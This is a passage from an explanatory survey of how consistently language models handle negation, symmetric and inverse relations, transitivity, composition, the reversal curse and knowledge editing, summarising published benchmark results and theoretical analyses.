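*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of newer models. The test uses questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. The 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions come from six question sets, two about general facts (PopQA and RippleEdits), two about reasoning and two about images. The negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The table shows how often each model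 repeated its original answer when asked the negated question, counting only cases where the original answer was correct.

| Model | PopQA (%) | RippleEdits (%) | Average of all sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 86.5 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 43.8 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 68.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44.6 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
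| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8 | 55.2 | 37.4 |

The averages for Llama and OLMo leave out the image questions, which these models cannot take.

Models repeated the original answer to the negated question more often when they were more confident in it, although high confidence that Madrid is Spain's capital should make Madrid easy to rule out. They also tended to give the same answers to different negated questions. A model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will do well on Spain but badly on France.

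Probably not all of these repetitions are contradictions. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. That could also explain the effect of confidence. Yoon and colleagues used a model to screen the questions, and it removed 17% for bad grammar, ambiguity or negating the wrong part of the question. But they told it to keep questions that were merely unusual. Asking whether the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is true or false would be a better test for contradictions.

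Gu and Chen (2026) used questions of this type in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. A model had to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. Some families ask about common knowledge, such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Others supply the facts, for example that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining now, and ask whether the ground is wet. Here one reformulation replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another uses the passive voice, which changes the wording but adds no logical step.

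| Model | Base question right (%) | All five right (%) | Passive voice (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Double negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

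Each of the last three columns shows how often a model got both the base question and that column's reformulation right. The passive voice is a useful control because it shows how much of the inconsistency comes from rewording alone. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on the passive voice but 72.4% on the contrapositive, so its difficulty is with the logic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only about a point lower on the contrapositive than on the passive voice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the passive voice than on either logical change. On this evidence, neither of these two models has a special weakness with negation.

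The "all five right" column is strict. A model that got each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 86% of families (0.97⁵), close to the score of GPT-5.4. A model whose five answers are consistent but all wrong also fails, so the measure is closer to an accuracy score than to a count of contradictions. The drop is larger on CondaQA, an older reading test described by Rezaei and Blanco. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, answered 54.1% of its questions correctly, but only 13.6% correctly across every edited version of the passage. People had made these edits by rewording the negation, changing its scope or removing it.

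### Symmetry and antisymmetry

Yes-or-no questions are an easy test of symmetric relations such as marriage, because a model can pass by associating the two names. Open questions are harder, especially if only one spouse is famous. A model may name a celebrity's husband but fail to name the celebrity when asked who the husband's wife is. Related failures include the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction cannot produce it in the other, and the missing spouse links in GPTKB, a knowledge graph built from a model's answers.

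With an antisymmetric relation, the model has to tell the two directions apart, because the relation can't hold both ways between two different things. A wheel is part of a car, so a car is not part of a wheel. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested this on pairs taken from features that people had listed for everyday objects and from ConceptNet, a public graph of commonsense facts. They first asked, for example, "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If the model answered correctly, they asked, "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A model therefore got no credit for rejecting the reversed pair if it didn't know that the wheel is part of the car.

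GPT-4 got both directions right for 69% of the ConceptNet pairs when asked questions, and for 66% when asked to judge statements as true or false. Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored around chance or well below it.

These scores also count the pairs that GPT-4 got wrong in the original direction, so they are not violation rates. The violation rate is at most 31% for the questions and 34% for the statements. For the questions, it was 31% if GPT-4 accepted all the original pairs. If it accepted 90% of them, 21 of every 90 accepted pairs failed when reversed, a rate of 23%.

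Proietti and Lenci also had GPT-4 list the parts of 847 objects. It named 11,627 parts, and a manual check of about 4,000 of them found 97.5% correct. When they asked GPT-4 about the parts it had named, it got both directions of the relation right for 81% of them when the prompts were questions and 75% when they were statements. Missing knowledge cannot explain most of these failures, since GPT-4 had supplied the facts itself. Listing the parts of a car seems easier for a model than judging a sentence that contains both "car" and "wheel".

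For the two Llama models, Proietti and Lenci also compared the probability of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" with that of their reversed versions. The correct sentence was more probable for about 75% of pairs, which was generally better than the models' prompted answers. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so word frequency alone cannot explain the preference. A model that answers "yes" to the reversed question may therefore still have information about the direction of the relation.

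### Transitivity and cycles

A relation such as "older than" is transitive because if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C. Proietti and Lenci left "part of" out of their tests because its transitivity is disputed. A feather is part of a wing and a wing is part of a bird, so a feather is part of a bird. But it is odd to call a branch part of a forest, even though a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest. One explanation is that "part of" covers several relations. A branch is a component of a tree, whereas a tree is a member of a forest. A test that treated "part of" as always transitive would count some sensible answers as violations.

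Order in time has no such exceptions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare every pair of items in a set, in both orders, and drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. If the answers are consistent, one can line up the items so that every arrow points forward, which is impossible if the arrows form a cycle.

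Suppose a model gives these answers about the three siblings:

- Ida was born before Nora.
- Nora was born before Per.
- Per was born before Ida.

Any two of these answers can be true together, but the three form a cycle, so a tester can tell that at least one is false without knowing anyone's date of birth.

The score is the number of arrows that one must reverse to remove all cycles, divided by N(N − 1)/2, the most that could need reversing with N items. For three siblings, the maximum is 3. Asking about each pair in both orders produces six arrows, and if the model repeats the answers above in both orders, two of them run from Per to Ida. Reversing those two removes the cycle, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. If the model contradicts itself about Per and Ida when the order changes, only one arrow needs reversing and the score is 33%.

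A model that always answers "before" gets the worst score, 100%, because every pair has two opposite arrows. This makes the test harder to pass by accident than one based on a violation rate. But the score does not measure accuracy, so a model that ordered people's birth dates alphabetically by name would score a perfect 0%.

Finding the smallest number of arrows to reverse is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of items grows. Lin and colleagues therefore used a quicker method, ranking the items by how many arrows point at each one and counting the arrows that run against this order. This count can overstate the inconsistency but never understate it. They could have computed the exact minimum for their sets of 20 items.

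The tests covered 12 models, with three sets of 20 items to order in time, and 20 US cities and 51 US states and territories to place on a map. An answer such as "northeast" adds one arrow to the east–west graph and one to the north–south graph. The table shows the inconsistency scores (lower is better) of eight models for two of the time sets and for the states.

| Model | Time, "ancient" set (%) | Time, "recent" set (%) | States, east–west (%) | States, north–south (%) |
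|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| o1-mini | 36.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 83.7 | 64.4 | 89.7 | 68.5 |

The best models' answers were almost perfectly consistent for the map and the recent items but not for the ancient ones, where the models probably have less knowledge and guess more. Model size did not reliably predict consistency. Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters was far less consistent about time than Llama 3 with 8 billion.

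Llama 3 8B's scores for the states differ sharply by direction. Lin and colleagues attribute the east–west problem to negative longitudes, since many models misjudge whether −82° lies east of −91°. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that reversed every such comparison would produce a mirror image of the map, which is wrong but free of cycles. The high east–west score means the errors varied between pairs or with the order in which the question named the two states.

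### Composition

Family trees are a natural test of composition, since a father's father is a grandfather and a mother's sister is an aunt. Lin and colleagues gave each model 10 relations among 11 people in an invented family of four generations and asked for all the others. The 10 relations determine every answer, so the score here is the share of wrong answers. It ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2 16B, with GPT-4o at 13.7% and Llama 3 8B at 68.6%. Most errors involved in-laws or someone's gender. DeepSeek-R1, which got 9.8% wrong, described one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

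A test with an invented map shows more clearly that composition itself can cause the failure. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the coordinates of 20 points, it made no errors comparing their positions. When they instead described how to get from each point to the next, about 72% of its answers were wrong. Both descriptions contain enough information to answer every question, but the second requires the model to add up a long chain of steps. o4-mini had no errors in one direction and 3% in the other.

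Property inheritance is a kind of composition in which the members of a class share its properties, as in the magpie example. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) describes a test built from a small knowledge graph. The models answered correctly about the vast majority of its individual links, but each failed more than 36% of the inheritance tests. Some inconsistency remained even after the team added the facts that all the models had missed to the prompt. Inheritance tests need care because many everyday generalizations have exceptions. For example, a model is right to answer that birds can fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins cannot fly.

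### Missing knowledge, misread questions and real conflicts

A model that accepts a premise but rejects the conclusion may hold conflicting information. It may also have guessed the premise or misread the question, or it may be biased toward "yes" or "no". Contradictory answers are a fault in any of these cases, but someone building a knowledge graph would handle each cause differently. BeliefBank, for example, removes contradictions by changing some of a model's answers, which is the wrong fix if the model only misread the question.

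Missing knowledge is the easiest explanation to rule out. Testers can put the facts in the prompt, as Lin and colleagues did for the invented family and map, or count only cases where the model first answers the original question correctly, as Yoon and colleagues did. But supplying the facts tests reasoning about a text instead of what the model learned in training. A correct yes-or-no answer may also be a lucky guess, so GPT-4's failures on parts it had listed itself are stronger evidence.

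Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, found that small OPT models could outscore larger ones on true facts because the small ones answered "yes" to almost everything. They therefore paired each true triple with one that had a randomly chosen wrong object and weighted the two kinds equally, so that a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Triples were treated as false if they were missing from the knowledge graph ConceptNet, which is incomplete, so a few may be true.

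Wrong objects also help testers detect misread negation, because a false statement can then call for a "no" without containing the word "not". If a model correctly rejects "Ida was born in Oslo" but wrongly accepts "Ida was not born in Bergen", it probably knows her birthplace but misreads the negation. When models gave the same answer to a question and its negation, Yoon and colleagues measured the same internal response to "not" as in the successful cases, but weaker. This suggests that negation affects the networks' internal processing even when it doesn't change the answer.

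Instability can also look like a logical failure. Suppose a model accepts "Marta is Ida's mother" but rejects the paraphrase "Ida's mother is Marta" in 15% of such cases. If it rejects the implied statement "Ida is Marta's child" in 18%, rewording alone could account for most of those violations. The relevant figure is the difference between the two rates, which is why Gu and Chen's passive-voice questions are useful. Sahu and colleagues tried to reduce instability before testing anything else. For each question, they combined five ways of asking with seven pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", and took the answer the model gave the highest probability.

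Earlier text can also affect an answer. BERT-large correctly completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with "Moscow", but when Kassner and Schütze put "Kiev?" in front of the sentence, it chose "Kiev". In most of their tests with such wrong answers, the effect largely persisted even when 20 neutral sentences separated the wrong answer from the sentence to be completed. A test that asks linked questions in the same conversation may therefore create conflicts, or hide them if the model copies its earlier answer. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids both problems.

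If a contradiction remains after all these controls, it most likely reflects a real conflict. None of these studies applied all the controls, so none reliably estimates how many contradictions reflect real conflicts.

### Written reasoning and newer models

Models that write out their reasoning usually do better on these tests. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model but trained R1 to reason, and R1's inconsistency on the ancient items was 9.5%, against 18.5% for V3. But, as in the SimpleQA results, reasoning does not seem to make up for missing knowledge. o4-mini made far fewer errors than GPT-4o about the invented family, but its inconsistency on a third set of time items, labelled "art", was 14.7%, against 4.2% for GPT-4o.

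Gu and Chen compared the same models with reasoning switched off and set to high. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of families with all five answers right rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. For GPT-5.4, the overall share stayed at 86.6%, but reasoning raised it from 50% to 94% on nested negation and lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". Excluding the questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4's share rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

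The drop on "all" and "some" came from answers of "Cannot be determined". With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions in this category, and all 119 counted as wrong. These answers are omissions rather than contradictions, and some may be defensible. In modern logic, "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B", because there may be no A. If some of the questions rely on that inference, the answer key is debatable.

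Asking models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. The most consistent model in the test was o4-mini, an older OpenAI model released in 2025 and built specifically for reasoning.

Newer models do not clearly do better on negated questions. In Yoon and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answers more often than Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. Within the Gemma 3 family, the average rate of repeated answers was lower for the model with 27 billion parameters (37.4%) than for the one with 4 billion (60.9%). None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

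## Experiments that teach one fact and test what follows

Researchers can't determine why a finished model lacks an implied fact just by testing it. If a model names Ida as Marta's daughter but can't say who Ida's mother is, its training text may never have covered the second question. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by inventing facts, training a model on them in a form they choose, and then asking it about something that follows from them. They then know that the training text contained everything needed to derive the answer but never stated it.

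### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of these facts, and the description always came first in another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, which might teach GPT-3 that such facts are reversible. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact for each order it appeared in, fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, and asked it about the facts in new wordings.

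| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order (%) | Correct when asked in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3 gave the correct name even a slightly higher probability than other names when it answered wrongly. In 12 training runs, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, statistical tests detected no difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name from the training set. The same failure occurred with a larger set of 40,000 documents, with different training settings and with a Llama model.

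When the team instead stated the fact in one order in the prompt and asked for it in the other, GPT-3 models of every size were right between 97% and 100% of the time. The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt but not one they had learned in training. A test that supplies its facts in the prompt, like Lin and colleagues' invented family tree, therefore cannot detect this failure.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Learning to predict B after A may add information about B to the network's representation of A, but the update does not favor adding information about A to its representation of B.

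They also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which produced 1,573 pairs. They then asked for a child of each parent, and GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. Because GPT-4 had supplied all the pairs itself, two-thirds of the time it failed to return a fact that its own earlier answer implied.

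This second test is weaker evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, so the reversal curse is only a likely cause of the result. A parent may also have several children, so the team asked each question ten times and counted a single correct reply as a success. GPT-4 may have been trained not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

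A model that cannot produce the reverse answer may still store some of the fact in its weights. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) for the finding that such models can sometimes pick the answer from a list. Like a yes-or-no question, a list puts both names in the prompt, so the model can start from whichever name it learned first.

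### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model that fails a reversal test might not know that "father" and "son" are inverses, or it might know this but be unable to recall names in the reverse of the order in which it read them. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people. For some of these people, the text included sentences such as "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave the second name and asked for the first.

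If the only training sentence about Jonas and Ida is "Jonas is the father of Ida," such a model may well answer "Who is Jonas's daughter?" but fail on "Who is Ida's father?", even though only the second question uses the relation stated in the sentence. Word order explains this pattern better than a missing rule does, and training on text in both orders reduced the problem.

Zhu and colleagues increased the number of invented families whose facts appeared in both directions. Above about 2,000 families, the models became much better at completing inverse facts about new people introduced in the prompt. But their accuracy on implied facts about people from the training text fell, to below 5% with 200,000 families. The models also remembered less about these people, which suggests that they had the rule but no longer had the facts to apply it to. Deeper networks remembered more about the people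 in the training text.

### Why forward training leaves the reverse facts at zero

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure with a model small enough to analyze exactly. It has one attention layer and learns about a number of married couples. The input has two tokens, a person s and a relation r, and the model scores every possible answer:

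scores = ½ W z_s + ½ W z_r

Here z_s and z_r are the vectors for the two tokens, and W is the matrix that training adjusts. Both terms have a factor of ½ because Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that the two tokens get equal weight. Each person's vector is all zeros except for a single 1, so multiplying it by W picks out one column. Alice's column lists how strongly the token "Alice" favors each answer.

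If we list the wives before the husbands, the part of W that concerns people has four blocks:

| | Input is a wife | Input is a husband |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is a wife** | Alice → Alice | Bob → Alice (reverse facts) |
| **Answer is a husband** | Alice → Bob (forward facts) | Bob → Bob |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the block for forward facts. Answering "Bob's wife is Alice" requires the block above and to the right, which the training data doesn't constrain because no example has a husband as its input. Many matrices would fit the data, but gradient descent favors simple ones and tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Ma and colleagues prove that in this solution the model gives every wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. This matches the GPT-3 result, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

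Their fix is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they fill the other two blocks. A calculation with one couple and no relation token shows why this matters. Let y be the entry for the reverse fact. With forward training only, W has the rows (0, y) and (1, 0), and its nuclear norm is 1 + |y|, which is smallest when y = 0. With the identity sentences, the rows become (1, y) and (1, 1). The norm is now √5, about 2.24, at y = 0 but only 2 at y = 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the data includes the reverse fact.

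The full theorem covers two or more couples and shows that the correct wife gets a higher score than anyone else. It assumes that every person is a single token with one spouse, that the attention stays fixed, and that the best solution is unique. It also assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the one for "husband", and that the vector for "name" is zero. This is the most demanding assumption, because it builds in the opposition between the two relations. Ma and colleagues defend it as an idealized version of what a model learns in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

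When the team fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, the fix raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%. They got a similar result for parents and children. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, so they had to replace it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The new sentence never mentions Bob, but it trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, so it is closer to reverse training than the theory suggests. The success rate also depended on the length of the names, falling from nearly 100% for one-token numbers to 10% for three-token names.

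Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model must be trained to produce a name before it can give that name as the answer to a reverse question. They trained models to fill in blanks in facts of the form "A > B", showing most facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. When the blanks could fall on A, BERT-large correctly answered 86.4% of the reverse questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. When the blanks never fell on A, reverse accuracy was 0% on all three datasets that allowed this comparison. Their measurements of the networks also suggest that a model that passes the test stores the two directions as separate entries. A correct reverse answer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a single fact it can use in either direction.

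### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. They suffer less from the reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that their training sometimes hides A and has the model predict it from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) provided early evidence that the training method matters. In that paper, GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

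Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that the usual explanation is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to fill a blank that comes before B, whereas the reverse question has the blank after B. In their one-layer model, a token B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A at a blank in position i:

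α_ij × Y_AB

Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A as the answer, and α_ij is the attention from the blank to B. In most modern models, position affects the attention but not Y, so both word orders use the same stored value. Training on one order increases Y_AB, which also helps the model answer the reverse question if the blank still attends enough to B. Jeon and colleagues show that, under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores in the two orders tend to rise and fall together.

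One-layer diffusion models trained on letter pairs in one order only got 34% to 56% of the reverse questions right, depending on sequence length, while a comparable left-to-right model got none. Changing how the model encodes position had the effect the theory predicts. On the shortest sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position also affected the stored values and 99.8% with a method that barely disturbs the attention.

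A link from B to A that ignores position may be too general, because antisymmetric relations such as "part of" hold in only one direction. Jeon and colleagues do not establish how a model learns what the inverse relation means, or when this mechanism makes the model wrongly reverse facts.

Results from a full-size diffusion model are mixed. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B".

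| Question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | 92.0 |
| Who is B's child? | 46.7 |
| Whose parent is B? | 24.9 |
| Whose child is A? | 24.5 |

"Whose child is A?" gives the child and asks for the parent, just as the trained question does, yet accuracy fell more than it did for the reversed question, "Who is B's child?" Some of the apparent reversal failure here is therefore sensitivity to wording. Berglund and colleagues' test avoids this problem because GPT-3 reached 96.7% accuracy on wordings it had not seen.

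### Inverse and composed relations in a larger graph

The reversal experiments mostly teach isolated pairs. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, taught models whole networks of facts. For each kind of rule, they took about 512 people and their relations from Wikidata, renamed everyone, and removed some facts that the remaining facts imply. They then fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on sentences that follow two links at a time. One version of the training text names the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other leaves her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts.

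The tests covered three kinds of missing facts:

| Missing fact | Middle person named | Middle person left out |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one inverse (successor and predecessor) | About 1% | 45% |
| Composition (a parent's parent is a grandparent) | About 1% | 73% |
| Inverse with several possible answers (parent and child) | Failed | Failed |

The 1% is an average over the first two rows. Detkov and Thomson took the most probable name in the graph as the answer, after excluding other correct answers such as siblings.

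They use a simple linear model to explain why leaving out the middle person helps. Each person is a vector and each relation is a matrix. When the text names everyone, the model can learn each link separately. When it has to get from Dana to Vera without seeing Ines, it helps if applying "parent" to Dana's vector gives something close to Ines's vector, because the next step can start from there. If this holds throughout the graph, following "successor" and then "predecessor" leads back to the starting vector for every round trip in the training data. With enough round trips, the two matrices must be inverses, so they also cancel out for pairs the model has seen in only one direction.

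The parent-child relation breaks this pattern because a parent can have several children. Going from Ida to Marta and back may lead to Nora instead. The parents in this Wikidata sample had 2.5 children on average. To test this explanation, Detkov and Thomson trained a small network on artificial family trees. The network recovered 99% of the missing facts when every parent had exactly one child, 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and at most 3% when that chance was 75% or more. Random false facts that disturbed the round trips to the same degree reduced accuracy by about as much. The same problem should affect other relations in a knowledge graph whose inverse can have several answers, such as "born in".

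The composition result holds in more natural text. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on encyclopedia-style articles about 1,019 or 4,086 people. With the middle person left out, the models correctly answered 87% to 90% of the questions about missing grandparents for the smaller group and 73% to 75% for the larger one. With everyone named, they correctly answered fewer than 1%.

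But these articles contain much of the answer. One includes the sentence "Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling", and the test asks for Charity's maternal grandfather. A model could pass by learning that "mother's father" means "maternal grandfather", which is closer to understanding a paraphrase than to combining two facts. Detkov and Thomson tested this objection in an artificial world, where removing such sentences cut accuracy from 92% to 50%. Some composition therefore remains without these sentences, but they did not repeat the check with the language models.

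Accuracy also fell quickly when one missing fact depended on another. In a different artificial world, a small network recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% of those that needed one other missing fact first, and 15% of those one step further away, though training on longer chains helped.

### Changing one stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model. It gives researchers similar control, because they know what they changed and can work out what else should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces the RippleEdits test to measure them. The test's edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. The recent facts are true, while the other edits replace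 a correct object with a wrong one of the same type.

Suppose an editor changes Ida's mother from Marta to Karin. The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on four kinds of questions after edits by three methods. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes, while ROME and MEMIT calculate changes to specific layers.

| What should hold after the edit | MEND (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
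|---|---|---|---|
| Karin's other children are now Ida's siblings | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The birthplace of Ida's mother is now Karin's birthplace | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| If Ida founded a company, its founder's mother is now Karin | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Ida's own birthplace stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

These figures count only edits that worked for the edited fact itself and questions for which the model knew the relevant facts beforehand, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The edits did carry over well to other names for the same person, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

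Later papers disagree about which ripple effects are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that models do worst on two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) says that they do worst on logical generalization. The answer seems to depend on the method, since in the table MEND does worst on two-step questions (middle rows) and ROME does worst on logical generalization (first row).

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, as it did for reversals. When Cohen and colleagues began their questions with "Imagine that" and the new fact, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored on average 29 points higher than after a ROME edit. GPT-3 did best overall, but it got only 31% to 69% of the questions in the first row right. In many of these failures, it declined to answer rather than giving a wrong answer.

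In a sample of 200 failures after ROME weight edits, Llama declined to answer in 45%, gave the old answer in 20.5%, and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. Popular entities were harder to edit consistently, probably because they have many more related facts that would need to change. On the first kind of question, GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits was 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones.

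Logic doesn't always determine the right answer after an edit. If a model is taught that Karin is Ida's mother, for example, the person who writes the test has to decide whether Jonas should still be Ida's father. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. It lists 12 open problems, including how to define the task and whether language models have editable beliefs at all. It also proposes a partly artificial test in which one can calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after the edit, and therefore how confident the edited model should be.

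How well an edit spreads also depends on how the model learned its facts. Kim and colleagues trained models with about 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families, leaving out who the mothers and fathers were in half of them. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, some models learned to infer nearly all the missing parents, while others trained with the same settings did not. The team then edited who was married to whom. Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly, but the edit reliably changed the implied facts only in a model that could already infer missing parents. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to a bilinear structure in the models' internal representations.

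Their task was easier than Berglund and colleagues' in one respect. Everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, so the question already contains most of the answer. A model that used the family and the relation but not the person asked about would be right a third of the time. No one has yet tested whether large models trained on ordinary text would behave the same way.

### From invented facts to ordinary training text

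Well-known facts appear many times in ordinary text, and in both directions. For such facts, the theory of Ma and colleagues predicts no general inability to reverse them, because any sentence that leads from Bob to Alice trains the model to fill the missing block. It does predict gaps where the text runs in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues also expected such gaps, and suggested that GPT-4 could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because few texts mention her before him.

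More text does not close these gaps by itself. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because a few entities get most of the mentions. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Roger Grosse and colleagues on models with up to 52 billion parameters, which found that pretraining examples in the same order as the question influenced the answer far more than examples in the reverse order. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure and notes that the proposed remedies all expose models to both directions.

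The specific percentages generalize less well. Berglund and colleagues included 30 facts in both orders and saw no benefit, but Zhu and colleagues' models learned the inverse rule from thousands of families. In one of Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds, accuracy on missing facts rose from 2% with 31 examples of the rule to 93% with 922. Pretraining supplies far more examples of common rules than any of these experiments, so a near-zero score after fine-tuning on a few dozen facts probably exaggerates the problem for large models. None of the studies taught invented facts to the frontier models of 2026, and the largest model in these controlled tests is GPT-3, from 2020.

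When a reversal failure leaves a fact out of a knowledge graph, a reasoner can fill it in, but only if the model has first been asked about Tom Cruise. A program that explores the graph from Mary Lee Pfeiffer may never reach him. Edits are riskier because the old answers can survive alongside the new one. An engineer who corrects one triple in a model's weights should therefore also test the facts it implies.

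## Measurements inside the network

When a model answers "Bergen" to one wording of a question about Ida's birthplace and "Oslo" to another, it may store the fact once but fail to retrieve it for some wordings. Or it may have learned separate associations, one linking "was born in" to Bergen and another linking "birthplace" to Oslo, with nothing to keep them consistent. In the first case, a better wording should retrieve the fact, but in the second, no wording gives the right answer to record in a graph. Answers alone rarely distinguish these cases, so researchers also examine what happens inside the network.

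### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state. The state at the last token of a question is especially useful because it can contain information from the whole question, and the model uses that state to compute the start of its answer.

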